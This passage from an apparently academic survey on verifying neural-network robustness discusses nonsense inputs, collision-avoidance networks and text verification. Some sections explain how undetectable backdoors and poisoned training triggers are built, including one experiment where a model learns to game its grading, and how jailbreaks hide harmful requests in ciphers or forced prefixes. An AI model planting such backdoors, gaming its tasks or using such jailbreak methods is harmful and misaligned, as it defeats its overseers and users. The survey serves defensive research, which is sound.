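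Whether it matters that static has no correct output depends on the property. Let $c(x)$ be the true class of an image $x$, and let $x'$ be a slightly altered version of $x$. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes three requirements that researchers commonly call robustness:

| Requirement on the altered image | Formula | Whose true class one must know |
|---|---|---|
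| The answer is correct for the altered image | $\mathrm{class}(x') = c(x')$ | The altered image |
| The answer is correct for the original | $\mathrm{class}(x') = c(x)$ | The original |
| The answer is the same as for the original | $\mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$ | Neither |

An image of static has no true class, so a formula containing $c$ has no meaning there. Comparing the network's answers on two inputs still makes sense, and all the definitions of global robustness in the previous section use such a comparison. Athavale and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that fairness has the same form. Two applicants who differ only in sex, for instance, should get the same decision. An auditor can check this for any pair of applications without knowing the right decision.

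A ban on certain outputs requires only a list of unacceptable outputs, not a right answer for each input. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier for neural networks, includes several such bans for aircraft collision avoidance. The verifier proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead. It ran out of time on a ban against advising a strong turn when the two aircraft are far apart in height, partly because that ban covered such a large set of inputs.

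Static has no correct output, which rules out guarantees of correctness but not guarantees of stability or bans on particular outputs. However, a stable network can still be wrong. If someone swaps a robust digit classifier's output labels for 3 and 8, every margin and stability proof still holds, but the classifier now misreads all the 3s and 8s that it used to read correctly. In the terms of *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, the lowest achievable rate of violations is zero if the network's answers are compared only with each other, but it cannot fall below the network's ordinary error rate if they are compared with the true class.

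A developer therefore needs an accuracy test on labelled images as well as a stability proof. If the classifier reads a scanned 7 correctly and with enough confidence, the proof guarantees that it also reads every slightly altered version of the scan correctly. Labelled scans are easy to get, so the lack of labels for static is not a problem.

The value of stability on static is less clear. If a classifier labels one image of static a 3 and a nearly identical one a 5, neither label is correct, so forbidding the change has no obvious benefit. The confidence-based definitions forbid such changes only where the network is confident. Confidently labeling static a 3 is a fault even if the label is stable, because it would mislead anyone who relies on the confidence score. But a classifier that confidently labeled all static a 3 would satisfy these definitions, so they detect overconfidence on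 noise only where the label is also unstable.

A better reason to want stability beyond the clearly meaningful images is that they have no sharp boundary. If someone gradually adds noise to a scanned 7, it eventually becomes unreadable, but people will disagree about when. A guarantee over the whole domain avoids the need to choose a cutoff, whereas one restricted to meaningful images requires a cutoff and may exclude images just beyond it that still matter to some readers.

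### What follows from a proof and from a counterexample

Let $M$ be the set of meaningful images, wherever its edge lies, and let $Q(x)$ be any property of the network at $x$. A proof over the domain $X$ carries over to $M$, but a counterexample need not:

$$\forall x \in X: Q(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x \in M: Q(x)$$

$$\exists x \in X: \neg Q(x) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \exists x \in M: \neg Q(x)$$

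The first line holds for any $M$ inside $X$, so we don't need to know what $M$ contains. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen can therefore use the whole domain as an over-approximation of the meaningful images.

This also exposes a gap in the sceptical argument. Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that the part of a guarantee that covers nonsense inputs is worthless. The guarantee also covers every digit that anyone will ever scan. It includes nonsense inputs because a statement about all pixel arrays is much easier to write down than one about all digits.

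The objection to including nonsense inputs is stronger when the proof fails. A counterexample made of static does not show whether the property holds for digits. Static can also make a successful guarantee weaker than necessary. Suppose that no digit with a margin above 5 changes class under the permitted changes, but one image of static with a margin of 30 does. The threshold for the whole domain must then be at least 30. The guarantee is true, but it excludes digits with margins between 5 and 30, which are also safe. If few digits have margins above 30, the guarantee has little practical use.

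Xie and colleagues examined such counterexamples in networks with ten hidden neurons, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They checked whether a network that assigns an image to a certain digit always does so with at least a set level of confidence. When they searched the whole domain with the verifier Marabou, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none that they saw resembled the original data. They also ran a search limited to images that a second network, trained to reproduce digits, classed as familiar, and they judged the resulting counterexamples far more meaningful. Abu Zaid and colleagues made a similar comparison with the digits 0 and 9 and also got meaningless noise from the unrestricted search. Neider is an author of both papers, so the second result is not fully independent confirmation.

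The evidence is a few selected pictures from very small networks, with no count of how many counterexamples were noise. Still, one would expect mostly noise, because the domain is so large that nearly all of it is noise and the search isn't biased toward digits.

But the property in these comparisons is reasonable only for digits, because it requires the network to be confident on every input, and a good classifier should be unsure about static. On many of the noise images that violated the property, the network therefore behaved as a user would want. A noise counterexample to confidence-based stability would be more worrying, because it would show the network giving a confident answer about static and a different one after a slight change. Xie and colleagues' comparison does not cover that case.

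A developer who gets a noise counterexample gains little by excluding it and searching again. The scores of these networks vary continuously, so if one input violates the property by a clear amount, its close neighbours do too, and there are far too many to exclude one by one. Applying the same change to real images is more useful. If the verifier returns an image of static for the flawed classifier described earlier, whose answer depends on the top-left pixel, the developer can try different values for that pixel in a few hundred scanned digits, and the flaw will show up immediately. If a different classifier keeps all the scans in their classes under such a test, its problem may be confined to noise, although a few hundred tests cannot prove it.

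### Aircraft encounters and movement statistics

The sceptical argument is strongest for images and text, and it hardly applies to the inputs of some other networks. The networks in *Reluplex* come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each takes five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Two aircraft could in principle meet at almost any combination of distance, angles and speeds, so nearly every point in the domain describes a possible encounter.

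Most of these points also have a right answer, or at least an agreed one. *Reluplex* explains that engineers developed the networks to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes that already assigns advice to sensor readings. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) combined important values of each input from domain experts into a grid of 2,662,704 encounters with known advice. The table is an imperfect reference, since a network varies smoothly between the table's entries and can sometimes do better. But at almost any point in the domain, one can ask whether a network's advice is correct, and that question makes no sense for an image of static.

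Because the inputs describe real situations, experts can also judge the counterexamples. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* examined a region containing encounters with a distant and much slower aircraft, in which "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score. *Reluplex* had already found violations of this rule in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and so may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. A counterexample to a different property revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had shown the same disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In *DeepSafe* (2017), the verifier found adversarial inputs in six groups of encounters, but the domain experts dismissed them as border cases of no great interest.

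Counterexamples can therefore be unimportant even in a domain without nonsense inputs. The aircraft engineers had a way to tell which counterexamples mattered, which a developer looking at static lacks.

The activity-recognition network that Athavale and colleagues verified with TwoSafe is a harder case. Its 561 inputs are statistics, such as means, minima and maxima, that a program calculates from short recordings of a person's movements, each rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Many of the combinations that the proof covers could not come from any recording, such as those in which a signal's minimum is higher than its maximum. Static could reach an image model if someone held a picture of it in front of the camera, but these combinations cannot reach the network as long as the program that calculates the statistics works. The small changes that the guarantee covers have the same problem,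 because they move each statistic independently, while a real change in someone's movements would alter many of them together.

The proof is still useful because it covers every possible recording without anyone having to describe which combinations of statistics are possible. If the network classifies any person's recording with more than 60% confidence, changing each input by up to 0.001 cannot change the answer. The counterexample that TwoSafe found for changes of 0.01 is much harder to interpret. If its two inputs are impossible combinations, they don't show that the network makes mistakes about people who are walking or standing. To find out whether it does, someone would have to look for a recording that produces similar statistics.

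The impossible combinations also didn't make the proof slow. TwoSafe completed the proof for changes of 0.001 in 1.4 seconds, without splitting the domain. Training had included a penalty on large weights, which is known to help verification. The proofs for the aircraft network, where nearly every input is possible, took far longer. The restricted box they cover appears to be a region that *SpecRepair* (2021) lists for a standard test property. In it, the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The proofs therefore don't cover the close encounters that the system is meant to handle.

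## Whether nonsense inputs reach deployed systems

The premise still to be tested is that nonsense inputs do not occur in use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, adopt it openly. Their definition of global robustness relies on an oracle $H$, an imaginary perfect judge that returns the true class of an image, or a blank if no class fits:

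$$\forall x: \quad H(x) = \mathrm{class}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; R_\varepsilon(x)$$

The oracle gives static no label, so the definition exempts it. Liu and colleagues concede that nobody has such an oracle and that the property is therefore nearly impossible to verify. Their experiments also exclude randomly generated inputs, an assumption they call practical, though that depends on the threat model.

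### Broken sensors and damaged files

Nonsense inputs reach deployed systems in ordinary use, even without an attacker. A failing camera can produce static or a black frame, and a program that opens a partly downloaded picture may fill the missing part with grey. Text systems probably receive more nonsense than image systems. A document read with the wrong character set turns into strings of odd symbols, and a language model that processes log files and web pages receives encryption keys and compressed data that no person would recognise as text. Such inputs may be a tiny share of the total, but if one file in a million is damaged, a service that handles a billion files a day receives a thousand damaged ones.

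Stability guarantees do little about these faults, though. Suppose a broken camera sends the digit classifier a stream of random static. A given pixel changes by at most 0.1 between two frames with a probability of 0.19, so all 784 pixels do so with a probability of about $10^{-565}$. A guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would therefore almost never apply to consecutive frames, and so would not ensure that they get the same answer. The operator would want the classifier to withhold its answer, or at least never to give the most dangerous one, such as "road clear" in a driving system. This requires a limit on confidence or a ban on certain outputs. A runtime monitor, which checks inputs before the network acts on them, could also catch many of these faults with little computation.

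Some faults produce inputs outside the domain. If a programmer forgets to rescale MNIST pixels from $[0,255]$ to $[0,1]$, the network receives values as high as 255, and a proof over $[0,1]^{784}$ does not cover these inputs.

### Tokens that a model barely saw in training

A language model's vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely or never appear in its training data, because developers usually fix the vocabulary before training, often using a different collection of text. The model then barely learns these tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents them. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

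In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched open models for such tokens. They picked out tokens with unusual embeddings and prompted each model to repeat them, which is easy for a token it has learned. Tokens that failed the test typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, or 128 to 1,280 tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000.

The inputs people recognise differ from those a network has learned to handle. For example, a question about a Reddit user is readable, so it isn't a nonsense input, but it may contain a token as unfamiliar to the model as noise. A guarantee restricted to readable text would cover this question, but one restricted to text that resembles the training data might not.

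### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Networks can be very confident about nonsense, so the confidence-based definitions of global robustness do not automatically exempt it, and the sceptic can still object to them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) demonstrated this overconfidence in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* by repeatedly altering images at random and keeping the versions that raised a network's confidence in a chosen class. After 200 rounds, the images looked like static, but an MNIST network's median confidence in them was 99.99%.

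The same method worked much less well on a network trained on ImageNet photographs, where the median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds. A variant that produced regular patterns instead of independent pixels reached 88%. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with fooling images as an additional class. New fooling images fooled the MNIST network as easily as before, but median confidence for the ImageNet network fell from 88% to about 12%. These networks are more than a decade old, and the images came from a deliberate search, so the experiments are evidence that networks can assign high confidence to nonsense images, but not that such images turn up by chance.

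Newer networks still have trouble with real images of unfamiliar kinds. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, compared methods for detecting such images. The simplest method rejects every image on which the network's confidence is below a threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 32% of images from other collections, such as photographs of house numbers and textures. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, it accepted 57%. Their proposed method lowered the CIFAR-100 figure to 14%, but none of the methods compared got below 23% on CIFAR-10.

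Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*, gave a mathematical reason for overconfidence. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If someone multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, the result moves outward in a straight line. Since there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from then on

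$$D(\alpha x)_i = \alpha \, (v_i \cdot x) + a_i$$

where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are fixed. Unless two classes tie, the class with the largest $v_i \cdot x$ pulls ahead without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

The one-pixel classifier behaves this way. Its confidence is 88% at $x = 1$ and within $10^{-16}$ of certainty at $x = 10$, where its margin is 38. But the theorem describes the limit as $\alpha$ grows, so it does not apply to pixel values confined to $[0,1]$. An image whose brightest pixel is 0.5 leaves that range as soon as $\alpha$ exceeds 2. The theorem does not explain the fooling images either, since they lie inside the range. Nor does it apply to sequences of tokens, which have no scale to increase. It is relevant to sensors without a fixed range, and to mistakes like the missing rescaling, where a pixel value of 255 would give the one-pixel classifier a margin of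 1,018.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

When an attacker chooses the input, it doesn't matter how often that input occurs naturally. Which inputs an attacker can deliver depends on how they reach the network. Someone who holds an object in front of a camera controls the pixels only roughly, because the lens and lighting also affect them. Someone who uploads a file can often set every pixel, and can then submit any image in the domain. The search that Nguyen and colleagues used needs only the network's confidence scores, so an attacker doesn't need the weights. Researchers have also found that unreadable strings can change how language models behave.

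Nonsense inputs don't always help an attacker. Getting static past a filter for banned pictures achieves nothing, because static means nothing to a human viewer. Static is useful when a machine acts on the model's output and nobody looks at the input, as with a lock that opens for a recognised face.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In the third threat model, the attacker builds hidden conditional behaviour into the network before deployment. This backdoor stays inactive until an input contains its trigger. The flawed classifier whose answer depends on the top-left pixel would be a crude backdoor if someone had built it that way on purpose.

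*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

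Their first construction uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the digit classifier, where each pixel is stored as eight bits, the attacker might treat the upper seven bits of all pixels as a message and hide a signature for it in the lowest bits. An added part of the network checks the signature and, if it is valid, overrides the classifier's answer. No pixel changes by more than one grey level out of 256, so the altered scan looks the same as the original. At standard security levels, the chance that the lowest bits of an ordinary scan form a valid signature is below one in $10^{38}$.

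Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be planted in any classifier if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. An examiner who can only submit inputs cannot tell the backdoored classifier from the original. Someone who can read the weights may notice the added part but cannot find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Further training may not remove the backdoor.

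A backdoored classifier has to be as accurate as a clean one on ordinary data, or a simple accuracy test would expose it. Its triggers must therefore be almost absent from ordinary data, so random sampling misses them. This is why a trigger can be an input that no natural distribution would produce. But a trigger doesn't have to look like nonsense. The altered scan is still a readable 7, with an unnatural pattern only in its lowest bits.

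The second construction is hidden even from an examiner who has all the weights and training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are drawn at random and then left unchanged. The attacker draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern, so that adding the key to an input flips the answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A version for ReLU networks relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points hidden in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

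Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well, so the key gives its owner no real advantage. Their own construction applies to deep networks with whole-number inputs and a fixed random first layer that strongly compresses them. Adding a secret pattern to any input changes the input a great deal but leaves the output almost unchanged. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an examiner detect this backdoor, and under standard cryptographic assumptions it is infeasible to find two very different inputs with almost the same output without the key. None of the definitions of global robustness forbids this behaviour, because they restrict only the effects of small changes to the input.

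### What a whole-domain proof does to a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose an efficient and sound verifier could prove that the networks from some honest training method are robust. It would never certify a backdoored copy, because that copy is not robust, so running the verifier would reveal which networks had the backdoor. The same training method therefore cannot allow both efficient certification and a backdoor that is undetectable even with access to the weights, at least for input changes of the size the backdoor uses.

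When a network can be certified, the Lipschitz certificates described earlier can rule out such backdoors, because they limit how much any small change to the input can affect the output, whether or not anyone knows the key. In the signature example, changing all 784 pixels by one level covers a Euclidean distance of only 0.11. The network of Tobler and colleagues was certified at a radius of 0.3 on most MNIST test images, so no backdoor of this type could work on those images. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a related defence that averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input. The averaged classifier is robust up to a chosen distance even if a malicious trainer built the original.

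Neither defence requires anyone to describe or recognise the triggers, and a description of meaningful images that relies on human judgement would miss a pattern in the lowest bits. This is the best reason to include unnatural inputs in a guarantee. However, the guarantee only protects against small changes. Adding a white patch of three by three pixels to a black corner moves the image a Euclidean distance of 3, ten times the certified radius. VHAGaR can treat a patch as the permitted change, so it could in principle rule out such a trigger in a small network.

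### The cryptographic assumptions after 2026

Several results from 2026 bear on the assumptions behind the backdoor theorems. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the refutation of a hypothesis that solving certain logic problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The backdoor theorems rely on a weaker assumption, that some problems have no polynomial-time solution. That assumption could still hold, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial.

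Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a derivation by ChatGPT that turns the refutation into attacks on problems closely related to the lattice backdoor. The attacks depend on further assumptions and improve the exponent only by roughly the square root of a logarithm, so they don't invalidate the theorem either.

In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, about $n^{\log n}$, which is much closer to polynomial than to exponential. But the lattice backdoor relies on the hardness of unstructured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on these and that its other findings strengthen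 their theoretical foundation. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that even for structured lattices, the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations against the weakest versions of current standards.

Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes a separate attack that weakens the signature scheme HAWK, but the signature backdoor works with any secure scheme, so an attacker could choose another. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) mentions further weaknesses found by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but as of 5 December no practical break of any encryption in use had been publicly reported. An efficient attack on arbitrary lattices would remove the support for the lattice backdoor, but the signature backdoor would remain possible as long as some one-way function is secure.

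### Triggers planted through training data

An attacker who cannot change the weights may still be able to add examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that triggers installed only through the labels of such examples cannot have the same secrecy. The training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from the labelled examples, so a defender with as many of them can recover the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. Kaneko found this pattern in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor who has never seen the backdoor fire does not have.

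Checking the poisoned examples on their own can also be misleading. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and training another copy of the model on them had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy responded in German to most prompts that mentioned Michael.

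They saw the same effect with other triggers. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tasks under a system prompt (standing instructions) that told it only to satisfy the grading program. In another, they put a white patch in the corner of MNIST digits from 0 to 4 and labeled those images 7, then tested the patch on other digits.

| Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poisoned data without the added clean examples | With clean examples | With clean examples, trigger absent |
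|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| A system prompt about grading | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| A white patch | Reads 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples leave it unclear whether the behaviour belongs to the task or to the trigger. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger lead the model to attach the behaviour to the trigger. Removing the names from the German experiment eliminated the effect. The researchers used small language models and did not test the effect in the original training of a large model. But they warn that a similar effect could arise by accident when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones, with a subject area as the trigger.

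### Whether most harm comes from readable inputs

Even if nonsense reaches deployed systems, a sceptic can reply that most harm comes from fluent inputs. People can misuse a chatbot by writing ordinary sentences. The language-model triggers in *Homeopathic Learning* are a first name and a readable instruction, and the fraudulent loan application looks like any other. A model proven to give stable answers on gibberish could still comply with a dangerous request in clear English.

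The reply is persuasive as advice on where to start, especially for language models that a developer trained in-house, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the rest of the domain, because attackers adapt to whatever a defence leaves out. Someone who plants a backdoor has a reason to avoid fluent triggers. If a model answers everyone called Michael in German, users will soon complain. A trigger of ten tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 is one of about $10^{51}$ possible sequences, so users will practically never enter it by accident. Inputs that ordinary users never send are therefore the most sensible place for an untrusted supplier to hide a backdoor.

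## What a property of all token sequences can say about a language model

A proof about every token sequence would cover a trigger of ten random tokens even if no one had guessed it. But someone first has to decide what should hold for every sequence. Researchers settled on stability under small pixel changes for images, but they haven't agreed on an equivalent for text.

### Why text has no small changes

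Raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 makes it slightly brighter. But a token's number is only its position in the model's vocabulary, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may have nothing in common. The smallest possible edit to a text replaces, inserts or deletes one token, which can reverse the meaning, as when "The film was good" becomes "The film was bad".

Suppose a classifier of film reviews had to give the same answer whenever two reviews differ in one token. At most 100 such edits turn any review of 100 tokens into any other of that length, so the classifier would have to give them all the same answer. The plain definition of global robustness for images fails for the same reason. Exempting inputs on which the classifier has low confidence solved the problem for images, because a 3 that gradually turns into an 8 passes through images that are hard to read as either. But the two sentences about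 the film differ in only one token, so there is no ambiguous sentence between them. A good classifier should be confident about both, so a confidence threshold high enough to satisfy the definition would exempt even the clearest reviews.

One could allow only edits that preserve meaning, like Albarghouthi's swap of "delightful" for "enjoyable". But whether an edit preserves meaning depends on the sentence and the task. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and another to recognise medical questions. Adding "not" to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" leaves it a question about machines. Putting "no" before "pain when straightening knee" may leave no medical question, so the researchers did not use negation on the medical data. They also cite a 2019 result by Jia and colleagues,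 in which changing "good" to "best" could alter whether one sentence follows from another.

A robustness guarantee for a model that writes text has to define what it means for the output not to change. Requiring exactly the same next-token probabilities would be too strict. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely leave a standard transformer in different internal states after the last token. They fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between the resulting states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts. Random initialisation then has probability zero of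 choosing weights in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result from internal states to next-token probabilities. Replacing a word with a perfect synonym therefore almost surely changes the probabilities, if only slightly.

An unmodified language model has this whole-domain property, but it has little bearing on safety because it does not limit how large or small the difference between two prompts' states is. It also depends on exact arithmetic. The smallest GPT-2 summarises a prompt in 768 numbers. With 16 bits per number, there are only about $10^{3700}$ possible states for roughly $10^{4800}$ prompts of 1,024 tokens, so some prompts must share a state. Nikolaou and colleagues found no such pair in billions of comparisons on six models.

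### The embedding gap

Verifiers work on numbers, so researchers usually measure changes to text in embedding space. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers and is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A small change to a sentence is then defined as a short distance in that space, so the definitions for images apply again.

This approach has a problem known as the embedding gap. Most points in embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, whereas every point in $[0,1]^{784}$ is at least an array of pixels. The embedding model is also imperfect, so neighbouring points can differ in meaning, and sentences with the same meaning can be far apart.

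Casadio and colleagues measured both effects on their two classifiers, using 6,800 sentences for the robot questions and 2,917 for the medical ones. An embedding model with 22 million parameters processed each sentence, and a network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons then classified it. They verified only the second network, which has about 4,000 weights.

They first drew a cube around each training sentence of the class they wanted to recognise, and used a verifier to try to prove that the network assigns every point in the cube to that class. To test whether the cubes were useful, they altered the sentences with typos, reordered words and similar changes, and counted how many of the altered versions fell inside a cube.

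They then replaced the cubes with what they call semantic subspaces. For each sentence, a program wrote several variants intended to mean the same thing, and the embedding model converted these into points. The researchers rotated the axes to match the main directions in which the data varied, then drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The rotation made the box tighter. The table gives the share of regions that a verifier called ERAN could prove and the share of altered sentences that lay inside the regions, whether or not those regions were proved.

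| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Semantic subspace | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

Volume is a poor measure of how much text a guarantee covers. The small cubes were easy to verify, but only ten of 11,209 altered medical questions lay inside one, so the proofs gave almost no protection even against typos. The semantic subspaces for the robot questions filled less than one part in $10^{22}$ of the smallest box around the training sentences, yet they contained almost half of the variants.

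A more precise verifier, Marabou, verified 11.7% of the semantic subspaces for robot questions and 61.6% of those for medical ones. Training the network on the worst points in such boxes raised these shares to 45% for robot questions and, with the strongest verifier tried, 88% for medical ones. However, the programs that drew the boxes shared some rules with those that wrote the test variants, so the boxes may be less useful on real questions than they look. In a later experiment that added rephrasings by the chatbot Vicuna, the verified boxes contained 21.7% of the variants of robot questions and 70.6% of the variants of medical ones.

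A proved box can also contain sentences that do not belong there. One box for questions about robots included "You a chump", a variant of the question "Are you a chump?", so the network is guaranteed to misclassify that sentence. Three of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions contained such an error, and none of the 989 medical ones did. These counts are minimums, since the researchers could only check sentences they had generated.

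People do not agree on which rewrites preserve meaning either. Two annotators compared 290 sentences with their altered versions. Each judged that most changes left the sentence in the right class, but their agreement about this was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They might both find two sentences similar and still assign them to different classes. Since the boxes are drawn around sentences chosen by such judgements, a proof about a box cannot be more reliable than that choice.

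Model size also limits verification. Without special training, switching to an embedding model with 2.7 billion parameters reduced the share of medical boxes that Marabou could prove from 58.7% to 13.4%. Casadio and colleagues say the best verifier can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, but BERT, a language model from 2018, has 110 million. They therefore suggest verifying a small filter that sends sensitive questions to a rule-based system before they reach the language model. In 2024 they turned their method into the first text benchmark for VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

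*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a language model's internal states. It learns a boundary between safe and unsafe states from labelled replies, then corrects any state that crosses the boundary during generation. Its guarantees depend on the learned boundary matching what people mean by safe, so the embedding gap remains.

### Which texts count as meaningful

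Even a perfect measure of similarity would not settle which sequences are meaningful. For the digit classifier, the meaningful inputs are readable digits, and people disagree only about the faint or noisy ones. Language models handle computer code, log files and data passed between programs as well as ordinary prose. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, list published attacks that hid harmful requests in code, ciphers and languages with little safety-training data. Shifting each letter of "attack" by one place gives "buubdl", which looks like gibberish, but a capable model can decode it. A guarantee restricted to fluent English would not cover any of these attacks.

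A meaningful prompt can also contain almost any string. For example, a user can define a new abbreviation or cipher and then use it, or include the contents of a damaged file and ask what is wrong with it. If the question takes 20 tokens and the file 80, there are up to $128{,}000^{80}$ such prompts, or about $10^{409}$, compared with the earlier estimate of $10^{111}$ plausible 100-token passages. These prompts still make up at most one in $10^{102}$ of all 100-token sequences, but a description of meaningful text based on ordinary prose would miss them.

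A chatbot can also reasonably answer the question about the damaged file by saying that the file is unreadable. Unlike the digit classifier, it can reply that an input is unintelligible, so the premise that nonsense has no correct output is weaker for text than for images.

### When an output is harmful

Bans on certain outputs worked well for aircraft collision avoidance, where the network chooses between five pieces of advice. The outputs of a language model are harder to sort into acceptable and unacceptable ones. "Yes" is a fine answer to most questions, but a dangerous one if someone asks whether it is safe to take strong painkillers with wine. It is also a false answer if a chatbot gives it to a user who asks whether they are talking to a person. A ban on harmful replies therefore has to refer to the prompt and the reply together:

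$$\forall s, y: \quad y \text{ is a possible reply to } s \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\mathrm{Harmful}(s, y)$$

Nobody has a formal definition of $\mathrm{Harmful}$ that a verifier could use. Harm can depend on facts outside the conversation, such as what the user already knows. Jiang and Haghtalab give the example of a user who gets a model to repeat a dangerous text, which tells the user nothing new. But forcing a model to begin with a few harmless words, such as "Sure, the answer is", can lead it to continue with information that the user did not have. In robotics, by contrast, the output is an action, and an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause damage.

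### Whether some input can produce any output

A ban on one exact text $y$ avoids these problems, because it only requires that no input makes the model write $y$. If the software samples tokens at random, this requirement fails for every $y$, because GPT models give every token a probability above zero, as Jiang and Haghtalab note. Any reply can therefore follow any prompt, although a reply of 40 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, would occur about once in $10^{240}$ attempts.

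They therefore treat the network as a deterministic function from input vectors to output vectors and ask whether it is surjective, which means that every output has at least one input that produces it. Their main theorem concerns a common building block of transformers:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and $f$ can be any continuous function, such as the feed-forward part of a transformer. The first term carries the input through unchanged. $\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector to a standard size:

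$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\|x - \bar{x}\| / \sqrt{d}} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the entries of $x$, training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Software also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

The idea is easiest to see with a single number. Let $g(x) = x + h(x)$, where $h$ is continuous and always between −1 and 1, and suppose the desired output is 5. At $x = 4$ the output is at most 5, and at $x = 6$ it is at least 5, so it must equal 5 somewhere in between. The proof for longer lists has the same structure:

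1. After centring and rescaling, a vector has length at most $\sqrt{d}$, however long it was before. The length of $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{d}\,\|\gamma\| + \|\beta\|$.
2. Because $f$ is continuous, its outputs on vectors of limited length also have limited length. Call that limit $M$.
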